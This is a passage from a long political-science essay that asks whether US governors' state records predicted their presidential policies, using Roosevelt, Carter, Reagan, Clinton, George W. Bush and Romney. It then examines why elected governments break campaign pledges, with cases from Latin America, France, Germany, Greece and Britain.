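The oldest example is also the closest copy of a state programme. In October 1931, as governor of New York, Roosevelt created the Temporary Emergency Relief Administration (TERA) to help the state's unemployed, and its board hired a social worker, Harry Hopkins, to run it. The agency gave people direct relief at first and paid work where it could. Harry Hopkins insisted on useful projects that paid the prevailing wage in cash and did not compete with private business, according to June Hopkins's *The New York State Temporary Emergency Relief Administration*.

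Roosevelt became president in March 1933, and Harry Hopkins almost immediately suggested repeating New York's TERA on a national scale. Living New Deal's *Federal Emergency Relief Act (1933)* dates the creation of the Federal Emergency Relief Administration to May 12. It was a partnership between federal, state and local governments, and Roosevelt put Hopkins in charge. The main change was in who paid. New York had started with $20 million and later needed a $30 million bond issue, which voters approved by four to one in November 1932 (Goldberg, *Temporary Emergency Relief Administration (TERA)*), but even that was too little.

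*The Political Economy of State-level Emergency Unemployment Relief* found that TERA reduced unemployment in New York, but Roosevelt had no such study when he copied the program as president.

Franklin Roosevelt's words as governor were also a good guide to what he did as president. Early in 1931 he said relief should take the form of insurance, with workers and industry both contributing. The Social Security Act of 1935 set up unemployment insurance and contributory old-age pensions. New York had begun paying pensions to poor old people in 1930, while he was governor, but funded them from taxes.

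Franklin Roosevelt's record on banks as governor of New York would have misled a forecaster. A large bank in New York City failed in December 1930, and the state did little to tighten its banking laws while he was governor. By the time he became president, the banking crisis was national and much worse. He closed every bank in the country within two days of taking office, and in June 1933 signed a law that created federal deposit insurance.

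### Carter's new way of budgeting

Carter governed Georgia from 1971 to 1975 and was proudest of reorganising the state government. He merged about 300 agencies and boards into 22. He also introduced zero-base budgeting, which he had read about in an article by a manager at Texas Instruments.

Most governments start each budget from last year's figure. A roads department that spent $50 million will argue about whether it should now get $52 million or $53 million, without anyone closely examining the first $50 million. Under zero-base budgeting, its managers describe what they would do with, for example, $40 million, $50 million or $55 million, and rank the options. Their superiors can then, in principle, cut an old activity to pay for a better new one.

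As a presidential candidate, Carter promised to cut about 1,900 federal agencies to 200. In April 1977 Congress gave him the power to submit reorganisation plans, which either chamber could block, and in 1978 it passed his civil service reform. But he fell far short of his goal of 200 agencies, and he persuaded Congress to create departments of energy and education, which raised the number of cabinet departments from 11 to 13.

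Carter could order zero-base budgeting without a new law, and he did so in his first weeks in office. Agencies used it for the 1979 budget, and the Reagan administration abandoned it in 1981. It produced a lot of paperwork and probably changed spending little.

A forecaster who had studied Carter's record in Georgia would therefore have correctly predicted both of his attempts but overestimated their results. Part of the trouble was how he dealt with legislators, which also carried over. Peter Bourne, a former Carter aide, told Governing magazine that Carter had felt contempt for the Georgia legislature and started out with the same view of Congress. Bourne said Carter did not realize that some members of Congress had extraordinary expertise and "gigantic egos."

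### What Reagan signed and what he wanted

The tax law that Reagan signed in his first year as governor of California was a poor predictor of the one he signed in his first year as president. In 1967, he signed a tax rise of nearly $1 billion a year, the largest that any state had passed. In 1981, he signed a law that cut income tax rates by 23 percent over three years.

Reagan inherited a deficit in California, and unlike the federal government, the state had to balance its budget under its constitution. His preferences showed more clearly in 1973, when he campaigned for Proposition 1, a ballot measure to limit state taxes and spending, which voters rejected. Proposals that a governor campaigned for can be more useful for forecasting than laws he had to sign, even if the proposals failed.

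The tax increase Reagan signed as governor of California in 1967 was a fairly good guide to how he would respond to a deficit as president. When the federal deficit grew, he signed a large tax increase in 1982 and smaller ones later.

Reagan's abortion record followed the same course as his tax record. In 1967 he signed a bill that eased California's restrictions. His biographer Paul Kengor told Governing that Reagan had expected the legislature to override a veto and thought he could at least make the bill less harmful. The number of abortions then rose sharply, and he regretted signing. Kengor believes this regret is one reason Reagan opposed abortion so outspokenly as president.

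Reagan had his own plans for welfare as governor. In 1971 he and the Democratic speaker of the state assembly, Bob Moretti, negotiated a law that tightened eligibility but raised payments to many of the families who still qualified. It also allowed an experiment that required recipients to work for their benefits. In 1981, at Reagan's request, Congress tightened eligibility for the main federal welfare programme and let states require recipients to work.

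According to Governing, the California deal was also something of a model for the national welfare law of 1996. That seems overstated, because the 1996 law relied on time limits and fixed grants to the states, and the California deal had neither.

A governor's record can be a poor guide to what he does as president, as Reagan's was on education. A 1980 campaign document boasted that he had expanded state aid to schools and universities and increased the number of state scholarships by more than 500 percent, according to Reason's *Who Loves the Guvs?*. As president, he tried to cut federal education spending and abolish the new Department of Education. He may have seen no contradiction, since conservatives thought schools were the states' job.

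### Clinton and welfare

Clinton governed Arkansas for nearly 12 years, and welfare was one of his main issues. In the 1980s the state required some mothers on welfare, including those with children as young as three, to look for a job and, if they found none, to do a period of unpaid work. Researchers randomly assigned applicants to this programme or to ordinary welfare, and found that the programme modestly raised employment and reduced welfare payments. Clinton also helped lead the governors' campaign for the Family Support Act of 1988, which expanded education, training and work programmes for welfare recipients nationwide.

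He then promised in his 1992 campaign to "end welfare as we know it". As president he let more than 40 states run their own welfare experiments, and in 1994 he proposed limiting benefits to two years, after which recipients would have to work, in a subsidised job if necessary. Congress did not vote on that plan. Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, and Clinton vetoed two of their welfare bills before signing a third in August 1996. The law ended the federal guarantee of cash assistance, gave states fixed grants, and set a five-year lifetime limit on federal benefits. House Democrats split 98 to 98 on the final vote.

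Clinton's record in Arkansas predicted the direction of his welfare policy well, but not how far it would go. Nothing he had done as governor suggested a five-year limit. The limit came mostly from the Republican Congress, so predicting it would also have required predicting which party would control the House.

Clinton's education policies also began at the state level. He was one of a generation of governors who used *A Nation at Risk*, a 1983 federal report on failing schools, to push for higher state standards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Education echoes in past campaigns* (2000). In 1992 he campaigned for higher standards and a voluntary national test. He signed two laws in 1994 that encouraged or required states to set standards, but Congress blocked the national test when he tried to introduce it in his second term.

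Bill Clinton's largest failure as president may have come from an approach that had worked in Arkansas. Hillary Clinton led a successful school reform there by negotiating with the main interest groups largely out of public view. The magazine Governing reports that a similar strategy contributed to the collapse of the Clintons' health plan. Washington had far more interest groups, and the health plan was far bigger.

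Arkansas voted Clinton out as governor in 1980 after one two-year term, and he won the office back in 1982 with a less confrontational approach. Martha Joynt Kumar, a presidential scholar, told the magazine that this experience helped him plan his re-election as president after Republicans won Congress in 1994.

### Bush's school tests

Bush's education policy is the best documented of the five cases. According to Education Week (1999), Texas already tested pupils in grades 3 to 8 and grade 10, and rated its schools and districts, when Bush became governor in 1995. The legislature had passed the rating system in May 1993, under his Democratic predecessor, Ann Richards. Bush's own education law of 1995 established charter schools, which are public schools with more freedom from state rules (City Journal). Because the testing and ratings predated him, some observers thought he was taking credit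 for other people's work.

For forecasting Bush's presidency, it mattered little who deserved credit for the Texas tests. Bush had kept the tests, expanded on them and made them the main achievement he talked about. In the first presidential debate, on October 3, 2000, he called testing "the cornerstone of reform" and cited Texas as his evidence, according to the Miller Center's *Debate promises*.

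Researchers disagreed about whether the tests had worked. Two weeks before the election, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) reported that Texas pupils had made only small gains on the national test, similar to those elsewhere, while their scores on the state's own test soared. An earlier study, also from the RAND Corporation, had praised the state's gains on the national test, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts. Bush did not change his plans. Politicians often adopt a policy as their own before anyone knows whether it works, so doubts about the evidence are a weak reason to expect them to drop it.

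The Republican Party's position was a more serious reason for doubt. In 1996 its presidential candidate, Bob Dole, had vowed to abolish the federal Education Department. Bush instead proposed to add about $5 billion a year to the department's $38 billion budget (Brookings), and he had to lobby to keep the call for abolition out of the 2000 platform, according to Education Next's *The Politics of No Child Left Behind*. On education, the 2000 platform followed the candidate's record, and a forecaster who relied on earlier Republican platforms would have been wrong.

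Experts at the time had different expectations. In January of the election year, Education Week (2000) noted that Bush had a clear record in Texas on standards, testing and accountability. In November, with the result still uncertain, analysts told the same newspaper that a closely divided Congress could make it hard for either candidate to change federal education policy significantly. *Bush Promises Swift Action On Education* (Robelen, 2001) reported that by January 2001 observers from both parties thought a bipartisan law was feasible, depending on which parts of his agenda Bush emphasised. One commentator for ASCD, an educators' association, later admitted that he had taken both candidates' promises for grand rhetoric.

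Three days after his inauguration, Bush published a 30-page plan called "No Child Left Behind" that closely followed his campaign proposals. He signed the finished law on January 8, 2002. The table compares the plan with the law.

| Proposal in January 2001 | Had Texas done it? | The law of January 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Test every pupil each year in grades 3 to 8 | Yes | Kept |
| Report results for each ethnic and economic group | Yes | Kept, with all groups to reach proficiency within 12 years |
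| Vouchers for pupils in failing schools to pay for private school | No; a plan Bush backed in 1999 had failed | Dropped, though pupils could move to another public school or get extra tutoring |
| "Charter states" with broad freedom over federal grants | Not applicable | Reduced to a pilot scheme |
| Yearly national test as a check on state tests | No | Every two years, with no penalties for low scores |

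The parts of Bush's education plan that Texas had already tried survived best. This could be because Bush cared most about them. The White House lobbied intensively to keep annual testing when an alliance of left-wing Democrats and conservative Republicans tried to remove it in the House. But Bush gave way early on vouchers, and his adviser Sandy Kress later said the administration could not have won a vote on them even in the House committee.

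Another explanation is that the Texas legislature had already shown which of these policies could win Democratic support. Democrats controlled it when it created the school ratings and when Bush signed his education law, so he arrived in Washington with ideas that some Democrats had already accepted. The voucher plan had failed in Texas. More generally, a governor's policy that passed a legislature controlled by the other party probably has a better chance in Congress than one that needed only the governor's own party. Reagan's welfare deal also fits this pattern.

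The House passed its version of Bush's education bill by 384 votes to 45, with Republicans casting three-quarters of the no votes, and the Senate passed its own by 91 to 8. The bill passed more easily because national policy was already moving the same way. A 1994 law had required states to set standards and tests, though the Clinton administration never withheld money from states that missed the deadlines. Several of Bush's ideas came from Democrats, and an aide to Senator Joseph Lieberman told the Washington Post that Bush had "essentially plagiarized our plan". If Al Gore had won in 2000, he too would probably have signed a law that put more federal pressure on schools. Bush's record as governor was therefore less useful for predicting such a law than for predicting yearly tests for every pupil from grade 3 to grade 8.

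By 2008 both parties' candidates had returned to their older positions on education, with Republicans favouring a smaller federal role, according to American School & University. In 2015 Congress replaced the No Child Left Behind Act with a law that kept the yearly tests but gave most decisions about failing schools back to the states.

Bush brought other parts of his Texas agenda to Washington. He had cut taxes in Texas, and in June 2001 he signed a federal tax cut worth about $1.35 trillion over ten years. According to Clarke Rountree, a professor whom Governing interviewed, Bush's White House office for religious charities and his support for sex education that taught abstinence also had their roots in Texas.

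### Romney's health law

Mitt Romney never became president, but his campaign shows the risk of relying on a governor's record. As governor of Massachusetts, he signed a law in April 2006 that required residents to have health insurance, helped people on low incomes pay for it and created a marketplace for buying it. The federal health law that Barack Obama signed in March 2010 used the same three elements. In 2012 Romney ran against Obama on a promise to repeal the federal law. He argued that a state could choose such a system but that the federal government should not impose it on everyone.

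Romney's record and platform pointed in opposite directions on health care. Because he lost, nobody can be sure which would have predicted his actions better, but it was probably the platform. No Republican in Congress had voted for the final Affordable Care Act bill, and repeal had become the party's main domestic promise. If Romney had tried to keep the law as president, his own party would have opposed him from his first day.

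Bush had also defied his party over the federal role in schools, and he won. Romney's position was harder because a Democratic president had adopted his idea. Once "Obamacare" was the issue, Romney's Massachusetts health care law was an embarrassment in a Republican primary.

### Which policies travelled

The table sorts the main cases by whether the governor had made the policy a signature cause and whether the national party agreed with it during the presidential campaign. These are judgements, and some cases could reasonably be classified differently.

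| Governor and state policy | Signature cause? | National party agreed? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt, work relief | Yes | Mostly | Federal version within ten weeks |
| Carter, reorganisation | Yes | Little interest | Attempted, with modest results |
| Carter, zero-base budgeting | Yes | Little interest | Adopted, then dropped by his successor |
| Reagan, tax rise | No | No | Large tax cut, then some rises |
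| Reagan, easier abortion | No | No | Opposite position |
| Reagan, tighter welfare rules | Yes | Yes | Federal version in 1981 |
| Clinton, work for welfare recipients | Yes | Divided | Much stricter federal law |
| Clinton, school standards | Yes | Mostly | Two laws, no national test |
| Bush, school testing | Yes | No, until he changed the platform | Enacted in his first year |
| Bush, tax cuts | Yes | Yes | Enacted in his first year |
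| Romney, health insurance | Yes | No | Promised to repeal the federal equivalent |

All five presidents at least tried to bring their signature causes to Washington. Only Reagan reversed himself, and only on policies he had signed under pressure. Party agreement seems to have affected how long a policy lasted more than whether the president tried it, since zero-base budgeting and Bush's strict school rules both lost support after their sponsors left office.

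Anyone who sorts these cases today knows which policies carried over, and may call a policy a signature cause for that reason. A forecaster can reduce this risk by identifying signature causes from what the candidate boasts about before the election. Bush's tests and Carter's reorganisation would both easily have qualified.

Many of a president's most important decisions are missing from the table because governors do not make them. The Iran hostage crisis dominated the end of Carter's presidency, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq dominated Bush's presidency. Georgia and Texas had no foreign policy that could have shown how either man would respond. They also had no currency policy and little trade policy.

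A governor usually has more power than a president over the same subject. A former head of the national governors' association argued in Fortune (2023) that governors traditionally have more legal authority than presidents, especially over budgets and in emergencies. For example, most governors can veto a single item in a spending bill. Reagan asked Congress for this power and never got it. Congress gave it to Clinton in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck it down two years later. A governor's state budgets are therefore better evidence of what he will ask for as president than of what he will get.

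Five presidents are enough to suggest patterns but far too few to estimate how often governors' policies carry over. If ten of twelve signature policies carried over, that would not establish an 83 percent chance for each of the next governor's policies. One president's policies are also not independent, because his skills and his Congress affected them all.

Voters also determine which governors' records can be compared with a presidency. Andersen and Weingart's *Governors and the White House* counts over 2,300 governors in the country's history, and those who become president tend to have records that appeal to voters outside their own states. Ron DeSantis of Florida campaigned for the 2024 Republican nomination on his fights against "woke" institutions, but only 17 percent of Republicans in a New York Times poll preferred that kind of campaign, while 65 percent preferred one based on law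 and order, according to Fortune. He lost the nomination, so his record was never tested in the White House as Bush's was.

Including only governors who won is less of a problem when forecasting what a governor would do if elected, because that forecast is also about a winner. But voters' reasons for choosing governors change. The Los Angeles Times' *Governors may not have edge in 2016 presidential race* reports that Americans preferred candidates with Washington experience after the Second World War and turned to governors again after the Watergate scandal. Four of the five presidents here took office after Watergate, and no former governor has won since Bush.

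### Do former governors favour the states?

Donald Kettl, a scholar of public policy, finds no sign in Governing's *Governors in the White House Aren't Always State-Friendly* that former governors give the states more money and freedom as president. Reagan ended General Revenue Sharing, a popular programme that gave states and cities federal money with few conditions, and cut spending on Medicaid. Clinton's welfare law gave states more flexibility, but critics say it weakened the safety net that states ran. Bush's school law imposed requirements that many states could not afford.

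Presidents who had never been governors did more for the states. Federal aid grew by two-thirds after inflation between 1965 and 1969 under Lyndon Johnson, and Richard Nixon led the creation of the revenue sharing that Reagan ended. States and cities received huge sums during the pandemic under Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Kettl's comparison does not separate the effect of a president's background from that of his circumstances. Johnson had large Democratic majorities and a growing economy, while Reagan openly wanted a smaller federal government. Reagan's party and platform would have been better guides to how he treated the states than his eight years as governor.

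Kettl suggests that former governors have so much to learn about foreign affairs and other federal business that they have little time for their old concerns. Former senators may also be better at the bargaining that helps states get money from Congress.

Preemption, in which federal law or action overrides state law, is a fairly direct test of whether former governors still favor state power as president. Bush, a former governor, said in January 2001 that he would try to trim federal regulation of the states. His administration went on to promote preemption, and Obama, a former senator, curtailed that policy in 2009, according to *Presidents, Preemption, & States* (2010). SoRelle and Walker conclude that neither party has a principled position on preemption. Each supports federal or state power depending on which helps its policies, so a forecaster should first ask which side the states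 are on in a given dispute.

### Do governors make better presidents?

Researchers have also studied whether experience produces better presidents. In 1947 the historian Wilfred Binkley looked at the 13 presidents since the Civil War and concluded that the seven former governors had been far more effective than the other six. Balz (2010), in *Ready to Lead on Day One*, used seven surveys in which experts had ranked the presidents to test whether years in various earlier jobs predicted a higher ranking. He found no evidence that political experience improves a president's performance.

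The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, reported that experience as a governor was associated with slightly better presidential rankings on average, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from none. Years in Congress went with worse rankings. Each year as a mayor went with a drop of more than three places, although only three mayors have become president. Sides (2011) describes a contrary result from Joseph Uscinski and Arthur Simon, who linked governing a large state to higher rankings. Analyses of so few presidents are unlikely to all agree.

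Balz measured how much experience presidents had and how highly experts rated them, so these findings don't show whether a governor's record predicts policy. Two governors who each served eight years count the same in such a study, even if their policies were opposite. A president can also follow his state record closely and still rank poorly. Carter reorganised agencies and introduced zero-base budgeting, as his Georgia record implied, but few historians rank him near the top.

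## When do governments depart from what they said?

All five former governors tried to bring their main causes to Washington, and governing parties in most rich democracies carry out most of their pledges at least partly. A simple theory of elections, set out by the economist Anthony Downs in 1957, predicts this. A party wins by offering policies that voters like, and it has good reason to carry them out because it wants to win again and voters prefer a party whose behaviour they can predict. Stokes (2001), in *Mandates and Democracy*, points out that this theory does not easily explain why a government would win on a popular policy and then drop it.

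The law doesn't stop governments from breaking election promises. When Tony Blair's government phased out a scheme that paid for children to attend private schools, the mother of one pupil took the government to court because Labour had promised to protect children who already had places. In 1999 the judge criticised the government but agreed that promises made before an election had no legal force.

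Governments depart from what they said for about six reasons. Several usually operate at once, and participants disagree afterwards about which one mattered.

### Other people stand in the way

A government that cannot get a promise past its opponents may drift, giving up its own position to get something else from them.

When George H. W. Bush accepted the Republican nomination in August 1988, he said, "Read my lips: no new taxes." He predicted in the same speech that Congress would keep pushing him to raise taxes and said he would keep refusing. Democrats controlled both chambers throughout his presidency. A 1985 law also required automatic spending cuts if the federal deficit exceeded set limits, and in 1990 it was about to exceed them by a wide margin. The Democrats would not agree to a plan that relied on spending cuts alone. On June 26, 1990, Bush announced that the solution would have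 to include higher tax revenue, and in November he signed a law that raised the top income tax rate from 28 to 31 percent. The reversal outraged his own party, and some people think it helped him lose the 1992 election.

Schneider and Thomson, in *Globalization and Promissory Representation*, write instead that Bush had assumed the growth of the 1980s would continue and that the unexpected recession of 1990 forced him to break his word. That can only be part of the explanation, because economists date the start of the recession to July 1990, just after his announcement. Growth had already slowed, and the government was paying to rescue failed savings banks, but the deficit had been large throughout the 1988 campaign.

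According to *Mandate and the Market*, whether left-wing presidents in Latin America move policy away from the market depends on how big their victory was and whether their party has a majority in the legislature. Coalition partners also block promises, which is one reason why parties that share power fulfil fewer of them.

### A shock changes the problem

Sometimes an event makes the promised policy look wrong to the people who promised it. Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats went into Germany's 2009 election wanting to keep German nuclear reactors running longer, and in October 2010 her coalition passed a law that extended their lives by 12 years on average. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within days Merkel ordered the oldest reactors in Germany to shut down, and by the end of June parliament had voted to close all the country's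 reactors by 2022.

The accident had not made German reactors any more dangerous. Merkel said it had changed her view of the risk, but her party also faced an important state election on March 27, which it lost. Nobody could have forecast the accident, but a forecaster could have noticed that many Germans already disliked nuclear power and that an earlier government had passed a law to phase it out. It takes a smaller shock to make a government break a promise that faces strong public opposition than a popular one.

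### The government learns something

New ministers see figures and secrets that they could not see in opposition. In October 2009 the Greek Socialists won an election after promising a stimulus package and pay rises above inflation. Later that month they announced that the year's budget deficit would be 12.5 percent of national income, compared with the official spring forecast of 3.7 percent. By May 2010 they were cutting public sector pay in exchange for emergency loans.

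It is hard to establish how much a new government has really learned about the public finances after taking office. Everyone in Greek politics already knew that the finances were poor, and any new government that wants to drop an expensive promise will be tempted to say that its predecessor hid the true state of the finances.

*When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) models a government's decision to depart from what it said. The title refers to Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist who in 1972 became the first US president to visit communist China. In the model, the government knows more than voters about what the country needs. Voters can't simply take its word, because they aren't sure how much it favours a policy for ideological reasons, but they can learn something from which government proposes the policy.

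Suppose selling the state telephone company would be the right decision in 20 of every 100 situations a country might face, and only the government can tell which situation it is in. A right-wing government likes privatisation, so it proposes the sale whenever it is right and often when it isn't. A left-wing government dislikes privatisation, so it hardly ever proposes the sale unless it is right.

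| | Right-wing government | Left-wing government |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes the sale when the country needs it | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Proposes the sale when the country doesn't need it | 64 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| All proposals | 84 | 12 |
| Share of proposals that the country needs | 20 of 84 (24%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |

Before hearing any proposal, voters think there is a 20 percent chance that the sale is needed. If the right proposes it, their estimate rises only to 24 percent, because the right would probably have proposed it anyway. If the left proposes it, their estimate rises to 83 percent. Cukierman and Tommasi show that under some conditions a government's chances of re-election even improve as its proposal becomes less typical of it.

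The example also shows why such reversals are unusual, since the left-wing government proposes the sale in only 12 of 100 situations. In a working paper on the same question, Cukierman and Tommasi (1997) concluded that reversals are infrequent because they tend to follow extreme and unlikely conditions.

The result depends on voters' confidence that the left has no other motive. If they suspect bribery and think a left-wing government would propose a sale in 20 of the 80 cases where it is unnecessary, instead of 2, the chance that a proposed sale is needed falls from 83 percent (10 of 12) to 33 percent (10 of 30). Voters in Argentina had some reason to suspect bribery in the 1990s.

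### The candidate never meant it

Carlos Menem, the Peronist candidate, won Argentina's presidential election in May 1989. *What Do Policy Switches Tell Us about Democracy?* (Stokes 1999) describes how Menem promised a *salariazo*, a big jump in wages, during his campaign. He supported state ownership of heavy industry, utilities and oil, expressed distrust of the export conglomerate Bunge y Born, and at first wanted to suspend payments on the foreign debt. Once in office, he chose an economy minister from Bunge y Born and privatised the national airline and the telephone company. His chief debt negotiator in Washington was a former right-wing opponent who had called for full repayment of the debt.

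Stokes asked Roberto Dromi, Menem's minister of public works, why Menem had not told voters about these plans. In extracts in Equality by Lot's *Stokes, Dromi and democracy* (2014), Dromi answered that a tenth of the workforce were government employees and that talk of privatising the airline would have set its workers against the campaign. He said Menem's team expected Argentines to disapprove of the reforms at first and later see that they were good.

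Another adviser, Rodolfo Díaz, told Stokes that economic conditions had changed just after the election. She doubts this, although hyperinflation did break out only then. Dromi's version is more believable in one respect, since he was admitting to a deception. But he had lost his job over allegations of corruption in the privatisations, so he had an interest in presenting the deception as public-spirited.

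Menem was one of many Latin American presidents who promised economic security and then imposed market reform. Stokes studied 44 presidential elections in the region between 1982 and 1995, comparing what each winner said about the economy in the campaign with what they did early in office. She placed both on a scale from "security-oriented" policies, such as job creation and gradual action on inflation, to "efficiency-oriented" ones, such as privatisation and free trade. Some winners campaigned for either kind of policy and delivered it, while others said so little that voters could not have known what to expect. In the chapter *Elections and Economic Policy in Latin America*, Stokes calls the presidents who promised security and then imposed market reform a "sizable minority".

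Her opening pages mention 12 such cases, or 27 percent of the 44. *Um giro da direita para a esquerda?* (Cunha Filho, Coelho and Pérez Flores 2012), which reviews her work, attributes to her a count of 16 switches among 27 winners who had campaigned on the left. Coders can reasonably disagree about how sharp a turn must be to count as a switch. On either figure, switches were common, and all of them went from left to right.

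Stokes then asked why presidents switched. Her campaign evidence and statistical comparison of elections both suggested that candidates hid their plans because they feared losing. But a politician who thinks voters will thank him later and one who expects to profit personally would both hide an unpopular plan, so this doesn't reveal their motives for switching. For the Argentine case, she relied on interviews such as Dromi's and concluded that at least some switchers believed they were acting in the voters' interest. She kept this conclusion despite the corruption, partly because dishonest officials would probably have found other ways to enrich themselves.

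If a president hides his plans because he expects good results to win voters round, his support should depend heavily on those results. Stokes's theory therefore predicts that growth matters more to the re-election of switchers than to that of presidents who kept their word. The fates of the best-known switchers fit this only roughly:

- **Menem** ended hyperinflation, changed the constitution so that he could run again, and won in 1995.
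- **Alberto Fujimori** campaigned in Peru in 1990 against a sudden "shock" of price rises and imposed an enormous one ten days after taking office. In 1992, frustrated by opposition to his economic policies, he sent tanks to close Congress, as Helmke (2025) recalls in *Susan Stokes*. The move was popular. He won again in 1995 and stayed in power until 2000.
- **Carlos Andrés Pérez** promised Venezuelans a general wage increase, and after taking office in 1989 he assured business leaders that none was coming. He survived two coup attempts before Congress removed him on corruption charges in 1993, even though the economy had grown by nearly 10 percent in 1991.
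- **Abdalá Bucaram** of Ecuador took office in 1996. Austerity brought protesters onto the streets, and Congress removed him less than seven months later.

Their parties could suffer as well. Lupu, in *Brand Dilution and the Breakdown of Political Parties in Latin America*, notes that Venezuela's two main parties won an average of 78 percent of the vote between 1958 and 1993, but only 3 percent in 1998. He argues that parties lose their loyal voters when their actions no longer match what they are supposed to stand for, and can then collapse if they also govern badly.

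Re-election is not good evidence that a policy switch served the public. *The Other Side of Neoliberalism* reports Stokes's own caution that presidents can avoid defeat by compensating people hurt by reform shortly before the next vote.

### A different faction wins

A campaign is a small organisation, so one adviser can sometimes get a promise into a speech before anyone who would oppose it notices. After the inauguration, the opponents have offices, budgets and access to the president, which they can use to resist the promise.

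On September 29, 2000, in a speech in Saginaw, Michigan, George W. Bush promised to require power plants to cut four kinds of emissions, including carbon dioxide. His new head of the Environmental Protection Agency, Christine Todd Whitman, took this as the administration's policy and defended it in public. Coal and electricity companies and conservative Republicans in Congress lobbied against it, while Vice President Dick Cheney was leading work on a new energy plan. On March 13, 2001, 52 days after taking office, Bush wrote to four Republican senators that he would not limit carbon dioxide from power plants.

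In the letter, Bush attributed his reversal to new information. He cited the power shortages in California and an Energy Department analysis finding that limits would push power companies from coal to natural gas and make electricity much more expensive. But California's electricity crisis had begun in the summer of 2000, and the department had published its analysis that December, before he took office. A change in whom he listened to explains the timing better than anything he learned as president.

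Fujimori may have sincerely opposed the economic shock when he campaigned against it, and his switch may have been partly a change of mind. Between his election and his inauguration he met international lenders in Washington and Tokyo, and he parted with the economists who had designed his programme.

### Markets and trade

Investors can punish a government faster than voters can. If they expect a policy to cause inflation or default, they sell the country's currency and bonds, and the government may run out of foreign money to pay for imports and debts.

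France is the standard European case. François Mitterrand's Socialists won in 1981 on promises of nationalisation and redistribution. Mitterrand nationalised banks and large industrial companies in 1982, as he had promised, but he abandoned his attempt to expand the economy through public spending and turned to austerity in March 1983, after repeated runs on the franc. Schneider and Thomson say the Socialists broke their 1981 promises under pressure from financiers, which is too strong given the nationalisations.

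The political scientist Daniela Campello extended Stokes's data to 89 Latin American elections between 1978 and 2006. According to Cunha Filho and colleagues, she found that most of the presidents who had campaigned on the left, 20 of 32, switched to market policies in their first year, and that none of the other 57 presidents changed direction.

Currency crises around the time of the inauguration accounted for 77 percent of the switches. Campello's explanation in *The Politics of Financial Booms and Crises* also accounts for their direction. A president who is short of dollars needs foreign lenders, who want market reforms. A right-wing president already favours them, so a crisis gives him no reason to change. Presidents with stronger constitutional powers were also more likely to switch, probably because they could act without much help from the legislature.

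If lenders' preferences determine which way presidents switch, a left-wing lender should be able to pull a president to the left. Cunha Filho and colleagues think this happened in Honduras. Manuel Zelaya, a wealthy landowner, won the presidency in November 2005 on a centre-right platform and spent his first year supporting a trade agreement with the United States. But Honduras imported all its fuel and burned oil to generate two-thirds of its electricity. In December 2007 he announced that it would join a Venezuelan scheme that sold oil on easy credit, and in 2008 he joined Venezuela's alliance of left-wing governments. The army removed him in June 2009. Campello did not count him as a switcher because she looked only at each president's first year.

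### Globalisation and broken pledges

Schneider and Thomson tested whether international economic ties also make governments in richer democracies less likely to keep their pledges. They used 7,770 pledges by parties that went on to govern, taken from the twelve-country data that Thomson and colleagues used. They gave each government a score on an index of economic globalisation, which combines trade and investment with the rules that govern them. Scores ranged from 40 to 91, with the United States in the 1970s and 1980s near the bottom and Ireland around 2000 near the top.

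They found that a rise of one standard deviation in the globalisation index (about 12 points) lowered the odds of fulfilment by 39 percent, after controlling for the type of government, economic growth, the decade and other conditions. They estimated that a party has a 68 percent chance of at least partly fulfilling a pledge when globalisation is one standard deviation below average, and a 48 percent chance when it is one above. (Applying their odds ratio of 0.61 to the 68 percent twice, once for each standard deviation, gives a figure nearer 44.) The result held when they compared governments only within the same country.

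Globalisation could make governments less likely to keep their promises because open economies are harder to predict, treaties forbid some of the things that parties promise, and companies that can move abroad lobby against others. The data support the last two explanations. Legal and practical globalisation each lowered fulfilment separately, but a measure of economic uncertainty had no significant effect.

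Schneider and Thomson's British example shows how a treaty can stop a government from keeping a promise. In January 2010 David Cameron promised to cut net migration from hundreds of thousands a year to "tens of thousands". People who had worked on the pledge told the researchers that the party leadership sincerely thought it was achievable. Cameron's coalition capped skilled workers from outside the European Union and made it harder to bring in foreign spouses. It could not cap workers from inside the EU, because Britain's membership gave them the right to come. Net migration fell at first, then rose again after 2012.

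Globalisation hindered right-wing parties less than centre-left parties in keeping their pledges. It had no significant effect on the 762 pledges made by the parties furthest to the right. A breakdown by type of pledge, available for six countries, fits this pattern. Promises to cut taxes or programmes were as likely to be kept in open economies as in closed ones, but promises to expand programmes or raise taxes were less likely to be kept in open economies. So were the remaining pledges, most of which were about regulation.

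I would be cautious about the difference between left and right. In a version of the paper from around 2021, Schneider and Thomson tested for it but said their theory did not predict it, because budget shortfalls and international rules can also constrain tax cuts and deregulation. The later version presents the same difference as support for the theory. The group of right-wing parties is also small and includes the 1988 Republicans, whose presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, famously broke his promise not to raise taxes.

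Parties in open economies make as many pledges as parties elsewhere, and slightly more of them are promises to expand something. Because these parties do not compensate by promising less, a forecaster has to discount their pledges, especially when a centre-left party in a small trading country promises new spending.

### Which signs come before the reversal?

Some of the causes leave evidence that anyone can see during the campaign. Others become obvious only when the outcome is known.

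| Promise | Visible beforehand | Clear only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Elder Bush, no new taxes | A Democratic Congress, and a deficit law that was hard to meet without new revenue | That he would give way, and in his second year |
| Merkel, longer lives for reactors | Strong public dislike of nuclear power | The accident in Japan |
| Greek Socialists, higher pay | Weak public finances | The size of the deficit |
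| Menem, big wage rises | High inflation and very low currency reserves | That his team already planned the opposite |
| Cameron, lower migration | EU citizens' right to work in Britain | How many would come |
| Younger Bush, carbon dioxide limits | His opposition to the Kyoto climate treaty, and his party's ties to coal | Which advisers would prevail |

Of the visible signs, a shortage of foreign currency has the best support, because Campello tested it across many elections. The promises themselves can cause such a shortage. Campello (2015), in *Currency Crisis, Policy Switch, and Ideological Convergence in Brazil*, describes how Brazilian markets collapsed during the 2002 campaign, when investors feared that the Workers' Party would undo eight years of liberalisation. Its candidate, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, promised in a public letter that June to respect existing contracts and control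 the budget, and he governed accordingly. A forecast based on the party's older programmes would have been wrong, but the letter was available four months before the vote.

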